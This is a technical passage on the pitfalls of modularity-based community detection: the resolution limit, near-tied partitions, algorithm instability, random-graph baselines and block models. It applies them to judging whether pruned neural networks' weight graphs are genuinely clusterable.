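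Good and colleagues trace the problem to the null model, which lets an edge from one cluster end anywhere in the graph. This describes a layered network poorly, because its edges only run between neighbouring layers. For example, if pruning has removed 90% of the weights in each layer, each neuron in the second and third hidden layers has about 51 edges. For 10 neurons chosen at random from each of these two layers, the null model gives an average of 3.3 edges between the groups. The true average is 10, since a tenth of the 100 possible connections survive. Ordinary connections between neighbouring layers therefore look three times as dense as expected, which makes clusters in different layers more likely to be merged.

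Fortunato and Barthélemy also found hidden substructure when they examined five real networks. They searched for the partition with the highest Q, then maximised Q again inside each cluster. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with 306 neurons, went from 4 clusters to 15, and a yeast gene regulation network went from 9 to 57. In both cases the finer partition had a lower Q for the whole graph (0.361 against 0.402 for the worm). They admit that searching inside a cluster ignores its edges to the rest of the graph and is not a safe procedure, but they checked that every smaller cluster still had more internal edges than the null model predicts.

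### How edge strengths move the limit

The edges of a weight graph have different strengths, and this can help or hurt. Berry, Hendrickson and colleagues (2009), in *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting*, repeated the derivation for weighted graphs and found that a cluster may disappear if its internal strength is below

$$\sqrt{\frac{W\epsilon}{2}}-\epsilon$$

where $W$ is the total strength of all edges and $\epsilon$ is the strength of the strongest edge between clusters. In a pruned network whose 40,000 edges have an average strength of 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 lowers the limit from about 140 to about 45. An $\epsilon$ of 4 raises it to about 280. Rescaling ReLU neurons changes these strengths without changing what the network computes, so it can also push a cluster from one side of the limit to the other.

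Berry and colleagues used the formula to design a remedy. They give each edge a new strength based on the share of the surrounding edge strength that lies on loops of three or four edges that include it. Edges inside a dense group lie on many more of these loops than edges between groups, so repeating the calculation weakens the edges between groups. On a ring of 1,000 five-node cliques, an ordinary algorithm found 108 clusters before reweighting, 263 after one round, and all 1,000 after five. The method could be tried on a weight graph, but a plain layered network has no loops of three edges, and the clusters would describe the new strengths rather than the network's own weights.

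Some weighted graphs have no resolution limit. Good and colleagues took the cliques from the ring and spread each one's two outgoing edges evenly over all the other cliques. With 30 cliques, every pair then shares an edge of strength 0.07, far below the expected 0.73. Merging cliques never raises Q, however many there are. An unpruned weight graph, where each neuron has at least a weak edge to every neuron in the next layer, is closer to this case than a pruned graph is.

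### Tuning the resolution

The best-known remedy is to multiply the chance part of the score by a number $\lambda$, the resolution parameter:

$$Q_\lambda=\sum_c\left(\frac{m_c}{m}-\lambda\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the ordinary Q. Merging clusters $a$ and $b$ raises the score only if $e_{ab}>\lambda d_a d_b/2m$, so larger values of $\lambda$ produce smaller clusters. In the ring of 30 cliques, setting $\lambda$ to 2 raises the merger threshold from 0.73 edges to 1.47, and each clique is again its own cluster. Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues describe using many values of $\lambda$ to see a brain network's structure at several scales.

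The ring is an easy case because all its clusters are the same size. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) proved in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* that if cluster sizes differ enough, no value of $\lambda$ gives the right partition. Their example has two identical cliques and one large group whose internal edges are random. A single edge connects each pair of these three groups. A good method should separate the two cliques and not split the random group.

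1. Let $d$ be the total degree of each clique. One edge joins the cliques, so they merge if $1>\lambda d^2/2m$. Keeping them apart requires $\lambda>2m/d^2$.
2. Let $m_S$ be the number of edges inside the random group. Random edges are never perfectly even, so a search can find a way to halve the group that cuts only a share $\alpha$ of its edges, with $\alpha$ somewhat below one half. Each half has a total degree of about $m_S$, so halving the group raises the score if $\alpha m_S<\lambda m_S^2/2m$. Keeping it whole requires $\lambda<2\alpha m/m_S$.

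A single $\lambda$ can meet both requirements only if $d^2>m_S/\alpha$. This condition does not include the total number of edges $m$, so the conflict does not depend on the size of the whole graph. If the cliques have 13 nodes each and nodes in the random group have 100 neighbours on average, no $\lambda$ meets both requirements once the random group has more than about 230 nodes.

Lancichinetti and Fortunato also tested the method on artificial graphs of 10,000 nodes with planted, well-separated clusters of 10 to 1,000 nodes. At every value of $\lambda$, wrong mergers and splits affected at least 10% of the nodes. The partitions they found scored higher than the planted ones, so a better search would not have helped. Infomap and OSLOM, two methods that do not maximise Q, did clearly better on graphs of this kind. But when the largest planted clusters were less than ten times the size of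 the smallest, maximising $Q_\lambda$ with a well-chosen $\lambda$ could beat both.

Maximising Q can merge some true clusters and split others, and a researcher can't tell from the partition alone which clusters to split and which to join. If it only merged clusters, the researcher could recover the true ones by looking inside each cluster for smaller ones. *Bad Communities with High Modularity* (2012) gives further examples where maximising the ordinary Q produces too many clusters and an arbitrarily inaccurate partition. Chen, Kuzmin and Szymanski (2015), in *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants*, recommend a different score, modularity density, which they say avoids both faults. Lancichinetti and Fortunato suspect that every method that optimises a single score for the whole graph has both faults to some degree.

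In a neural network, the sizes of the functional parts are among the things a researcher hopes to learn, so there is no independent way to choose $\lambda$. Studies that use the n-cut fix the number of clusters, which also sets the scale by hand.

### Many partitions with nearly the same score

The ring of 30 cliques has two best partitions. If we number the cliques around the ring, one partition pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, while the other pairs 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and finally 30 with 1. Both score 0.888, yet they share no clusters. There are 1,860,498 ways to leave each clique alone or pair it with a neighbour, and all of them score between 0.876 and 0.888.

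Good and colleagues show that near-ties like these are normal in graphs with clear groups. If a graph has $k$ groups with equal total degrees and few edges between them, merging any two lowers Q by at most $2/k^2$, which is 0.005 for 20 groups. The number of ways to combine the groups ranges from $2^{k-1}$, when they form a chain, to the number of ways to partition $k$ objects, when every group has edges to every other. For 20 groups, that is between 524,288 and about 52 trillion. Many of these combinations score badly (putting everything in one cluster gives zero), but Good and colleagues prove that for the ring, the number scoring within 10% of the maximum grows exponentially with the number of cliques. As the number of clear groups grows, the best partition therefore becomes harder to find and less distinct from the alternatives.

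Scores get even closer when clusters contain subgroups. Suppose the best-scoring partition contains the clusters {a, b} and {c, d}, where a, b, c and d are subgroups with the same total degree. Regrouping them as {a, c} and {b, d} changes Q only by the difference in the number of edges between paired subgroups, divided by $m$. If each original pair shares 60 edges and each new pair shares 50, regrouping lowers Q by 20/40,000 = 0.0005 in a graph with 40,000 edges.

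According to Good and colleagues, the problem tends to be worse in weighted graphs. Dense graphs also have many more near-ties for the best score than sparse ones, and an unpruned weight graph is both weighted and dense.

In the ring, the high-scoring partitions keep the cliques intact and differ only in how they combine them. High-scoring partitions of real graphs can differ in other ways too. Good and colleagues sampled partitions of the metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis, which has 482 nodes and 1,223 edges. They found a broad plateau of high scores with no clear peak. To learn where the partitions on it differed, they kept only the largest clusters of each and lumped the rest together. With the nine largest clusters kept, the average difference between partitions fell by just 0.05%, and with only the two largest, almost half of it remained. The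 partitions therefore differed mostly in their big clusters, which are the ones a researcher would interpret first. Partitions of a random graph with the same degrees, which has no real clusters, agreed more about the largest clusters than partitions of the real network did.

### Why scores of different networks are not comparable

The third column of the ring table has another lesson. The cliques and their connections are identical in every row, but Q for one clique per cluster rises from 0.809 to 0.892 as the ring grows. For $k$ similar clusters, each with $e_{\text{in}}$ internal edges and $e_{\text{out}}$ edges leaving it, Good and colleagues derive

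$$Q=\frac{1}{1+e_{\text{out}}/2e_{\text{in}}}-\frac1k$$

The first term measures how well separated the clusters are, and it is always 0.909 when each clique is its own cluster. The second term depends only on the number of clusters. In large rings, the best partition merges cliques, which makes some of the edges between them internal, and the maximum Q approaches 1.

Fortunato and Barthélemy show that the highest Q a connected graph with $m$ edges can reach is about $1-2/\sqrt m$, which is 0.89 for 330 edges and 0.99 for 40,000. They suggest using Q only to compare partitions with the same number of clusters. Good and colleagues advise against comparing the exact scores of different graphs. They point out that a graph of 118 million web pages, in which an algorithm found a Q of 0.984, might be very different from a random graph with the same degrees without being especially modular.

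Maximum Q is hard to compare between neural networks of different widths. If a wide network has a higher maximum Q than a narrow one, its clusters may be better separated, or it may just have more of them. Pruning also complicates comparisons because it changes the number of edges.

### How the search works, and why runs disagree

Finding the highest Q is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large graph. Most researchers use a fast approximate algorithm, and the most popular is Louvain, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It works as follows:

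1. Put every node in a cluster of its own.
2. Visit the nodes one at a time. Move each to the neighbouring cluster that raises Q the most, or leave it where it is if no move raises Q. Keep going round until no single move helps.
3. Turn each cluster into one node, add up the edges between clusters, and repeat step 2 on this smaller graph. Stop when nothing changes.

The clusters that the Louvain algorithm finds depend on the order in which it visits the nodes, which most implementations choose at random. Blondel and colleagues thought, based on early tests, that this order had little effect on the final modularity score, Q. That is consistent with degeneracy, since two runs can produce quite different clusters with nearly the same Q.

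On the ring of 30 cliques, the first pass of Louvain finds the cliques and the second merges them into pairs. Depending on the order in which it visits the cliques, the second pass can leave a single clique between two pairs. Merging that clique with either pair would lower the score, because they have only one edge between them and the expected number is 1.47. Taking a clique from a neighbouring pair would break up one pair to make another, for no gain. The algorithm therefore stops with a score from 0.884 to 0.888, depending on how many cliques remain single. Blondel and colleagues recommend looking at the earlier passes as well as the final one, and here the first pass contains the right answer.

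*From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) shows that Louvain can also produce clusters that are internally disconnected. A node that holds two halves of a cluster together can move to another cluster when that raises Q. The halves then stay in the same cluster with no path inside it connecting them, and the algorithm cannot separate them once step 3 has turned the cluster into a single node. In tests on six large networks, up to 25% of Louvain's clusters were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Running the algorithm again from its own result raised Q but produced more disconnected clusters. Researchers often assume that nodes in a cluster of a biological network share a function, and Traag and colleagues warn that this defect could lead them to attribute a shared function wrongly.

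The Leiden algorithm adds a step to Louvain before turning clusters into nodes. It breaks each cluster into single nodes and rebuilds it, merging a node only with parts of the same cluster to which it is well connected. It chooses at random among the mergers that raise the score, favouring larger gains, so a cluster may split into several parts that can later move to different clusters. This guarantees that every cluster is connected and that, after enough repetitions, no subset of a cluster's nodes can move elsewhere and raise the score. Leiden is also faster than Louvain, and its best scores were slightly higher on the test networks (0.839 against 0.826 for a network of co-authors). But it still maximises Q, so it still has the resolution limit and the near-ties.

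In *Analyzing Modularity Maximization in Approximation, Heuristic, and Graph Neural Network Algorithms*, Aref and Mostajabdaveh (2023) measured how often fast algorithms find a partition with the highest possible modularity (Q). They computed the best partitions exactly for 104 graphs, none with more than 2,812 edges. Eight fast algorithms, including Louvain and Leiden, found a best partition for an average of 43.9% of the graphs, though the most successful, Combo, did so for 90.4%. Partitions that scored slightly below the best tended to differ from it proportionally more in their clusters than in their scores. On a graph of Facebook friendships, Combo found 13 clusters with a Q of 0.7157709, while the best partition had 28 clusters and a Q of 0.7157714. Another algorithm found a partition with a lower Q, 0.7153755, that was closer to the best one.

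Exact search is worthwhile where it is possible. Aref and Mostajabdaveh cite a study in which exact maximisation recovered known clusters more accurately than 30 other methods. But the pruned classifier's graph has about 14 times as many edges as the largest graph they solved.

### Comparing and combining runs

Since one run may be unrepresentative, an obvious check is to run the algorithm many times and measure how well the partitions agree. Most measures start from mutual information, which is how much knowing a node's cluster in one partition reduces uncertainty about its cluster in the other. The popular normalised version (NMI) does not correct for chance agreement. For the graph of two triangles, a common form of NMI gives a similarity of 0.56 between the two-triangle partition and the one that puts each node in its own cluster. Adjusted mutual information (AMI), one of the measures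 that Aref and Mostajabdaveh use instead, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and gives 0.

Even a corrected measure can be misread. The two best partitions of the ring have no cluster in common, yet their AMI is about 0.65 because both keep the nodes of each clique together. A moderately high value can therefore reflect stable small groups inside arbitrary clusters. Partitions can also agree because the algorithm favors certain kinds of partition. Good and colleagues compared Louvain with simulated annealing, a slower search that sometimes accepts moves that lower Q. In the bacterium's network, the average density of clusters varied less than half as much among Louvain's partitions as among those from annealing, so twenty similar Louvain runs do not show that other good partitions are rare.

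Consensus clustering combines many runs of a clustering algorithm into one partition. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, record for each pair of nodes the share of runs that put them in the same cluster. They drop the shares below a chosen threshold, use the rest as edge weights in a new graph, and run the algorithm many times on that graph. They repeat this process until all runs agree. On artificial graphs with planted clusters, the consensus of 150 runs was closer to the planted clusters than the average single run for all four algorithms they tested in detail. On the *C. elegans* nervous system, the consensus was more stable than the best single run for five of six algorithms.

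The ring shows how much the result can depend on the threshold. Suppose that half the runs return one of the two best partitions and half return the other. Nodes in the same clique are together in every run, and nodes in neighbouring cliques are together in half of them. A threshold just above one half removes all the edges between cliques, and the consensus recovers the 30 cliques that no single run found. With a threshold below one half, 25 edges of strength 0.5 join each clique to the next, for a total strength of 12.5. The null model predicts only 1.5, so maximising Q will merge neighbouring cliques again, more readily than before. Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues describe a version that replaces the threshold with a comparison between each share and what random shuffling would give. It would not keep these cliques apart either, because nodes in neighbouring cliques are together half the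 time, and shuffling would put two nodes together only about 6% of the time.

Averaging removes differences between runs but not mistakes they share. When the planted clusters were well separated, one of Lancichinetti and Fortunato's algorithms gave much the same wrong answer each time, and the consensus reproduced it. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) tested a method that combines many high-modularity partitions to avoid spurious clusters. The method did poorly at both predicting missing edges and describing the observed ones.

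There may also be no single partition to find. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) shows two different partitions of one network that both have a Q of about 0.54, and notes that some nodes may have no clear consensus cluster. *Revealing Consensus and Dissensus between Network Partitions* (Peixoto, 2021) shows that when the good partitions vary too much, no single summary of them can in general be consistent. If half the good partitions put a neuron in one cluster and half put it in another, a consensus partition will still assign it to one of them, which hides the uncertainty.

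### Sound scores and arbitrary clusters

The Q of 0.888 for the ring of cliques is correct, and the ring is full of dense groups. Almost any high-scoring partition would support that conclusion. But the search put cliques 7 and 8 in the same cluster only by chance, since an equally good partition puts 8 with 9. Similarly, a high maximum Q for a neural network is weak evidence that a particular set of forty neurons belongs together.

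A wrong partition can distort tests of function, because researchers ablate the clusters it defines. If each clique in the ring carried out one subtask, ablating a cluster from the best-scoring partition would harm two subtasks at once, and the network would look less specialised than it is. If the search instead split one functional group in two, ablating either half might harm the same subtask, or do little harm if the other half could compensate. An ablation test can therefore fail because the partition was wrong, even if the network has separable parts.

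A successful test is more informative because it gives direct evidence about the ablated neurons, however they were chosen. It still doesn't show that the cluster's boundary is in the right place, because a set containing most of a functional group plus some unrelated neurons could also pass. Ablating sets of neurons that stay together across algorithms, random orders and values of $\lambda$ would be more convincing. Repeating the ablations with several high-scoring partitions would also show how much the result depends on which partition is used.

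## High scores in graphs with no groups

Graphs without groups can have a Q above 0.3, the low end of Newman and Girvan's range for networks with strong groups. Many researchers read any score above 0.3 as a sign of modular structure. But a sparse graph can score that high by chance, a tree scores well because removing a few edges cuts it into large branches, and a layered network can score well just because it is deep. To interpret a neural network's score, we need to know what a comparable network without groups would score, and it is not obvious which networks are comparable.

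### Scores from luck alone

The simplest random graph joins every pair of nodes with the same probability $p$, so it has no built-in groups. If we choose a partition before looking at the edges, its Q will be close to zero. Maximum Q is higher because the search uses the edges to find a partition that fits their chance arrangement.

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) gives an example of a random graph with 200 nodes and $p=0.02$. It has about 400 edges, so each node is connected to about four others. A random division of the nodes into seven equal clusters puts about 8 edges inside each cluster. The best division into seven typically puts about 36 edges inside each, so 63% of all edges are inside clusters and Q is 0.49. Guessing at random would almost never produce such a division, but there are so many ways to divide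 200 nodes that some are this good.

A rough argument shows that this luck has a larger effect when nodes have fewer edges. If the nodes are split into two random halves, a node with $d$ edges has about $d/2$ going to each half, but the two numbers typically differ by around $\sqrt d$. Moving nodes to the half where they have more neighbours therefore increases the share of edges that lie within the halves by an amount of order $\sqrt d/d=1/\sqrt d$.

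Reichardt and Bornholdt (2006), in *When are networks truly modular?*, derived a formula from the physics of spin glasses, magnets whose atoms pull on one another in random and conflicting ways. Physicists had already worked out the fewest edges one must cut to divide a random graph into equal parts. Using that result, Reichardt and Bornholdt found that five parts give the highest score, and that for $N$ nodes

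$$Q\approx0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

where $pN$ is the mean degree. For the 200-node graph this gives 0.48. Guimerà and colleagues had proposed $(1-2/\sqrt N)\,(2/pN)^{2/3}$, which falls faster as the mean degree grows.

McDiarmid and Skerman (2019), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, settled the disagreement with a proof. Unless $p$ is close to 1, the maximum Q of a large random graph with a mean degree of at least 1 lies between two constant multiples of $1/\sqrt{pN}$, so Reichardt and Bornholdt had the right rate. The proof is part of a result with three phases:

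| Mean degree | Maximum Q as the random graph grows |
|---|---|
| At most about 1 | Tends to 1 |
| Above 1 but bounded | Stays away from both 0 and 1 |
| Growing without limit | Tends to 0 |

In the sparsest phase, the graph consists of many small, disconnected pieces. If we treat each piece as a cluster, no edges run between clusters, and the score subtracts very little for the within-cluster edges expected by chance.

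Random graphs can score highly even if all their nodes have the same degree. When every node has exactly three edges, the maximum Q of a large random graph is between 0.667 and 0.790, according to *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025). The lower figure comes from a loop that passes through every node once, which such a graph almost always contains. This loop uses two thirds of the edges. Cutting it into many long stretches and making each one a cluster puts nearly two thirds of the edges inside clusters, while the chance part stays close to zero.

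### Pruning raises the random score

The image classifiers of Filan and colleagues have 1,818 nodes and nearly 400,000 weights, so their mean degree is about 440. Pruning 90% of the weights lowers it to about 44. According to Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, this raises the maximum Q of a random graph with the same numbers of nodes and edges from 0.04 to 0.14. The tenfold drop in mean degree accounts for most of the increase, a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Pruning 99% of the weights would raise this maximum to 0.46.

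*Modularity and edge sampling* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2021) studies how randomly removing edges from a graph affects its maximum Q. If we keep each edge with the same probability, the maximum Q is unlikely to fall much as long as enough edges remain, but it can rise a great deal unless the mean degree also stays large. For example, a single clique has a maximum Q of 0, but thinning a large clique to an average of four edges per node raises the maximum to nearly 0.5.

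Pruning a neural network usually removes the smallest weights, not random ones, so it may also expose groups that those weights had obscured. A higher Q after pruning is consistent with both explanations.

### Trees and bottlenecks

A tree is a connected graph without loops. A tree with $n$ nodes has $n-1$ edges, the fewest that can connect them, so no part of it is dense. *Communities and bottlenecks* (Bagrow, 2012) showed that trees can still have modularity scores close to 1.

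One of his examples is a tree in which the root has 11 children and each descendant has 10, continuing for four generations, for a total of 12,222 nodes. If each of the 11 main branches is a cluster and the root is left by itself, only 11 of the 12,221 edges lie between clusters, and Q is 0.91. With $z$ children per node (and $z+1$ for the root), the score of this partition approaches $z/(z+1)$ as the tree gets deeper. Louvain often found partitions that scored higher. On random trees whose nodes had four children on average, its mean score was 0.98.

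These clusters score well because few edges leave them. A high Q requires only these bottlenecks between clusters, although people usually describe a good cluster as also being dense inside.

The pruned classifier has about 22 times as many edges as a tree with the same nodes, so it is far from this extreme. The problem is more serious for graphs that keep only a network's few strongest connections. Bagrow warns that missing data can raise Q in the same way.

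### A high score from depth

Adding edges reduces the effect of chance on the score, but it does not remove the effect of layers. A network might have 12 layers of $n$ neurons each, with every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer by equal weights. Neurons in the same layer then have identical connections, so the only division in the network is by depth.

Now cut it into four blocks of three consecutive layers. There are $n^2$ edges in each of the 11 gaps between layers, and 8 of these gaps are inside blocks. The first and last layers each have a total degree of $n^2$ and the others $2n^2$, so the two outer blocks have $5n^2$, the two inner blocks $6n^2$, and the whole network $22n^2$. This gives

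$$Q=\frac{8}{11}-\frac{5^2+6^2+6^2+5^2}{22^2}=0.727-0.252=0.475$$

The width $n$ cancels out, so a wider network scores the same. Three blocks of four layers score slightly higher, at 0.483. At 256 neurons per layer, a random graph with the same numbers of nodes and edges would score about 0.04.

The high scores arise because the usual null model doesn't match layered networks. The same mismatch makes clusters in different layers more likely to merge. Under the null model, about 9% of the edges here would join neurons in the same layer, 75% would skip at least one layer, and only about a sixth would join neighbouring layers. In fact every edge joins neighbouring layers, so a block of consecutive layers looks like a group.

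The effect grows with depth. The uniform network's maximum Q is 0 with two or three layers, but blocks of layers score 0.167 with four layers, 0.3 with six, and 0.625 with 24. A chain with one node per layer gets the same scores. Guimerà and colleagues calculated that the maximum Q of a long chain of $S$ nodes is about $1-2/\sqrt S$, which is 0.8 for 100 nodes. *Bad Communities with High Modularity* relies on the same property of chains, that cutting them into pieces of similar size can raise Q even though they have no natural place to cut.

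Filan and colleagues' classifiers have only six layers, counting inputs and outputs, but even this shape can produce a respectable score. If all the weights were equal, putting the inputs and the first hidden layer in one cluster and everything else in another would give a Q of 0.32.

One way to correct this is to change the null model inside the formula. For neuron $i$ in one layer and neuron $j$ in the next, the expected number of edges becomes

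$$\frac{k_i^{\text{out}}\,k_j^{\text{in}}}{m_\ell}$$

where $k_i^{\text{out}}$ is the number of edges from $i$ to the next layer, $k_j^{\text{in}}$ is the number of edges into $j$ from the layer before, and $m_\ell$ is the number of edges between the two layers. All other pairs have an expected value of zero. In the uniform network, the expected number for neighbouring layers is $n\cdot n/n^2=1$, which is exactly the observed number, so every partition scores 0.

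### What the random copies should keep

The other way is to keep Q unchanged and compare the network's score with the scores of random graphs that share some of its features. McDiarmid and Skerman suggest that a score should at least exceed the typical maximum for a random graph of the same density. The uniform 12-layer network easily passes that test, so the random graphs need to share more than its density. The table compares some options.

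| What the copies keep | What a higher score could reflect besides groups | Uniform 12-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of nodes and edges | Layers, unequal degrees, unequal weights | Far above the copies |
| Each node's degree | Layers, unequal weights | Far above the copies |
| Layers, and the number of edges between each pair | Unequal degrees within a layer, unequal weights | Same as the copies |
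| Layers, and the set of weights between each pair | Neurons with unusually strong or weak connections overall | Same as the copies |
| Layers, which edges exist, and the set of weights | Neurons with unusually strong or weak connections overall | Same as the copies |

In Reichardt and Bornholdt's derivation, the score of a random graph depends on how much its edges vary in strength relative to their average. Both missing edges and unequal weights add to this variation. A few very large weights therefore raise the score that a search can reach by chance, even if every possible edge exists.

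The fourth row is the per-layer shuffle that Filan and colleagues used. It controls for depth and for the distribution of weights, but it evens out differences between neurons. In a trained MNIST network, pruning may leave some inputs, such as the corner pixels, with hardly any connections, while a shuffled copy spreads the connections over all the inputs. Copies that preserve more of the trained network's features can hide real groups, however. Those in the last row have exactly the edges that survived pruning, so if pruning has produced real groups, the copies will have them too and the comparison may miss them.

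The copies must also go through the same search for the best partition as the network. McDiarmid and Skerman warn that comparing the network's best partition with random partitions of the same graph is "likely to give a false positive". In any graph with edges, a partition that assigns nodes to clusters at random has an average Q below zero, so even a random graph's best partition will look good by comparison.

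### Z-scores

Researchers often summarise the comparison with random copies as a z-score,

$$z=\frac{Q_{\max}-\langle Q\rangle}{\sigma}$$

where $\langle Q\rangle$ is the average maximum Q of the copies and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A common rule is to call a score significant if $z$ is above 2 or 3. This rule produces both false positives and false negatives: some graphs that most people would say have no groups get a high $z$, and some whose groups are widely accepted get a low one.

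False positives are easy to produce because $\sigma$ is so small in large graphs. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that in a random graph with $m$ edges, the probability that maximum Q differs from its average by $t$ or more is below $2e^{-t^2m/2}$, so $\sigma$ is at most $2/\sqrt m$. With 256 neurons per layer, the uniform 12-layer network has 720,896 edges, so $\sigma$ is at most 0.0024. This network has no groups, yet its z-score is more than 180 when compared with random graphs of the same density. Even a trivial difference can have a high z-score in a large graph. With a million edges, a Q just 0.01 above the random average gives a $z$ of at least 5, so the excess itself is worth reporting along with $z$.

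Real groups can be missed, as in Reichardt and Bornholdt's test graphs, which have 128 nodes in four equal groups and 16 edges per node. If 7 of each node's edges stay in its own group, instead of the 4 expected by chance, the true partition has a Q of 7/16 − 1/4 = 0.19. A random graph of the same density can reach about 0.23, so the search is likely to return an accidental partition with an unremarkable score.

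The maximum scores of random graphs also do not follow a normal distribution, so the usual conversion from $z$ to a probability is wrong. Counting how many random copies score at least as high as the network avoids this problem, but it does not correct an unsuitable null model.

Testing each cluster separately also does not establish whether a graph has real groups. Bagrow used a test that finds the member of a cluster with the fewest neighbours inside it and calculates how likely that many would be if the member's edges were random. About 91% of the clusters that Louvain found in one regular tree passed. In a network of 133,319 mathematicians linked to their advisers, Louvain's partition had a Q of 0.95, but only 2.4% of its clusters passed. Bagrow notes that these clusters could still correspond to important schools of mathematics, and that passing the test shows only that a cluster differs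 from the null model.

### Fitting a model of the groups

A significant Q does not show that the partition as a whole is meaningful. Suppose a graph is random except for one small, very dense group. Its maximum Q may be well above that of the random copies, but the search will also divide the remaining nodes into meaningless clusters. Peixoto's (2021) review of community detection methods makes this objection to testing Q and recommends a different approach.

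Peixoto distinguishes descriptive methods, which look for a partition with some desirable property, from inferential methods, which infer what process could have generated the graph. To decide which kind we need, we can ask whether our conclusions would change if we learned that the edges were random. They would if we wanted to claim that the clusters are a neural network's working parts, but they might not if we only wanted to divide a graph into convenient pieces. Maximising Q is descriptive, and in his example it finds 15 clusters in a random graph whose nodes all have five edges. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) likewise calls the need to compare Q with a null model "not very satisfying" and turns to a model that generates groups.

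That model, the stochastic block model, assigns each node $i$ to a group $g_i$ and joins nodes $i$ and $j$ with a probability $\omega_{g_ig_j}$ that depends only on their groups. Fitting it means finding the groups and probabilities that best explain the observed edges. A degree-corrected version also gives each node its own factor, so some members of a group can have many more edges than others.

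Choosing the groups that make the graph most probable can find groups in a graph that has none. Even a uniformly random graph has a most probable partition, which *Counting the number of metastable states in the modularity landscape* (2018) describes as "nothing but an overfit". Newman (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, showed that maximising modularity is a special case of this procedure, for a degree-corrected model in which all groups have the same internal density and all pairs of groups have the same density between them. Maximising modularity therefore has the same weakness.

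To prevent overfitting, one can choose the model that gives the shortest complete description of the graph. This description length is

$$\Sigma=-\log_2P(\text{graph}\mid g,\omega)-\log_2P(g,\omega)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to list the edges once we know the groups, and the second is the number needed to describe the groups and their probabilities. Extra groups reduce the first term but increase the second. In a random graph, they usually add more bits to the second term than they remove from the first, so the shortest description has only one group.

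Choosing the shortest description works differently from maximising Q, as the uniform 12-layer network, again with 256 neurons per layer, shows. With a single group, it takes about 2.9 million bits to specify which of the 4.7 million pairs of neurons share an edge. With one group per layer, it takes about 11,000 bits to record every neuron's layer, plus a short list of which layers connect, and together these determine every edge. Splitting a layer further would only add bits, so the best description has 12 groups, one for each layer, with no edges inside any of them. A block model can find these groups because it does not require groups to be dense. In a trained network, it would reveal something new only if it found groups within the layers.

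Fortunato and Hric (2016) explain in their user guide to community detection that choosing the block model with the shortest description also produces a resolution limit. The size of the smallest group it can detect grows as the square root of the number of nodes. A nested block model, which also groups the groups, reduces this to logarithmic growth.

Some groups are too faint for any method. Suppose that a large sparse graph has two equal groups, and that each node has on average $a$ edges within its group and $b$ edges to the other. The theoretical limit that McDiarmid and Skerman cite works out as

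$$(a-b)^2\ge a+b$$

With four edges per node, a block model can in principle find the groups if at least three of those edges stay inside the group. With 44 edges per node, about 25 inside and 19 outside are enough. At this limit the true partition has a Q of $1/(2\sqrt{a+b})$, where $a$ and $b$ are the mean numbers of edges per node inside and outside the group. That is roughly half the Q that chance can produce in a random graph with the same mean degree, so groups at the limit would look worse than chance if judged by Q.

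The inference also depends on the model's assumptions. A basic block model assumes that edges are independent once we know the groups, and that members of a group are interchangeable. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so the first assumption is doubtful for neural networks. If connections change gradually from one neuron to the next, the model may still divide the neurons into groups because it can only represent structure as groups. Without degree correction, it may group neurons by how many connections they have. To use the sizes of the weights, a researcher must also choose a probability distribution for them, and a poor choice can create extra groups that only compensate for the bad fit.

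## Trained networks compared with shuffled copies of themselves

Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Many of the trained networks had clearer clusters than all their copies, though usually not by much. But networks that had memorised random labels for images of noise also had clearer clusters than all their copies, so a network can pass this test without having learned a task with recognisable parts.

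### Finding the clusters

To look for partitions with a low n-cut, Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which replaces the search through partitions with a calculation on matrices. If $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees, the normalised Laplacian is

$$L_{\text{norm}}=D^{-1}(D-A)$$

An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per node, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. The algorithm has three steps:

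1. Compute the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
2. Give each node $k$ coordinates, which are its entries in those eigenvectors.
3. Sort the nodes into $k$ clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping points that lie close together.

If a graph consists of $k$ disconnected pieces, all the nodes in a piece get the same coordinates, so step 3 is easy. Weak edges between the pieces shift the coordinates only slightly. For the two triangles joined by one edge, the first eigenvector has the same value at every node. The second is 1 for A and B, 0.59 for C, −0.59 for D, and −1 for E and F, so the sign of the second eigenvector separates the triangles. The method can miss the partition with the lowest n-cut.

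The 2021 study used 12 clusters and made 50 or 100 shuffled copies of each network. An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used 4 clusters and 320 copies. In both, a network counts as significantly clusterable if its n-cut is lower than that of every copy. A network no different from its copies would have the lowest n-cut by chance about once in 51 tries with 50 copies, and once in 321 with 320.

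### Which networks beat their copies

In the 2021 study, MNIST networks trained with pruning and dropout had an average n-cut of 8.35, compared with 9.25 for their shuffled copies, and all five passed. But networks trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, scored 10.06 and their shuffled copies 2.72, so shuffling made them far more clusterable.

Most of the small convolutional networks did not pass, but all of the large ones did. Other researchers had trained the large ones on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Among networks of intermediate size, those with the VGG design passed reliably when Filan and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of photographs, with both dropout and pruning.

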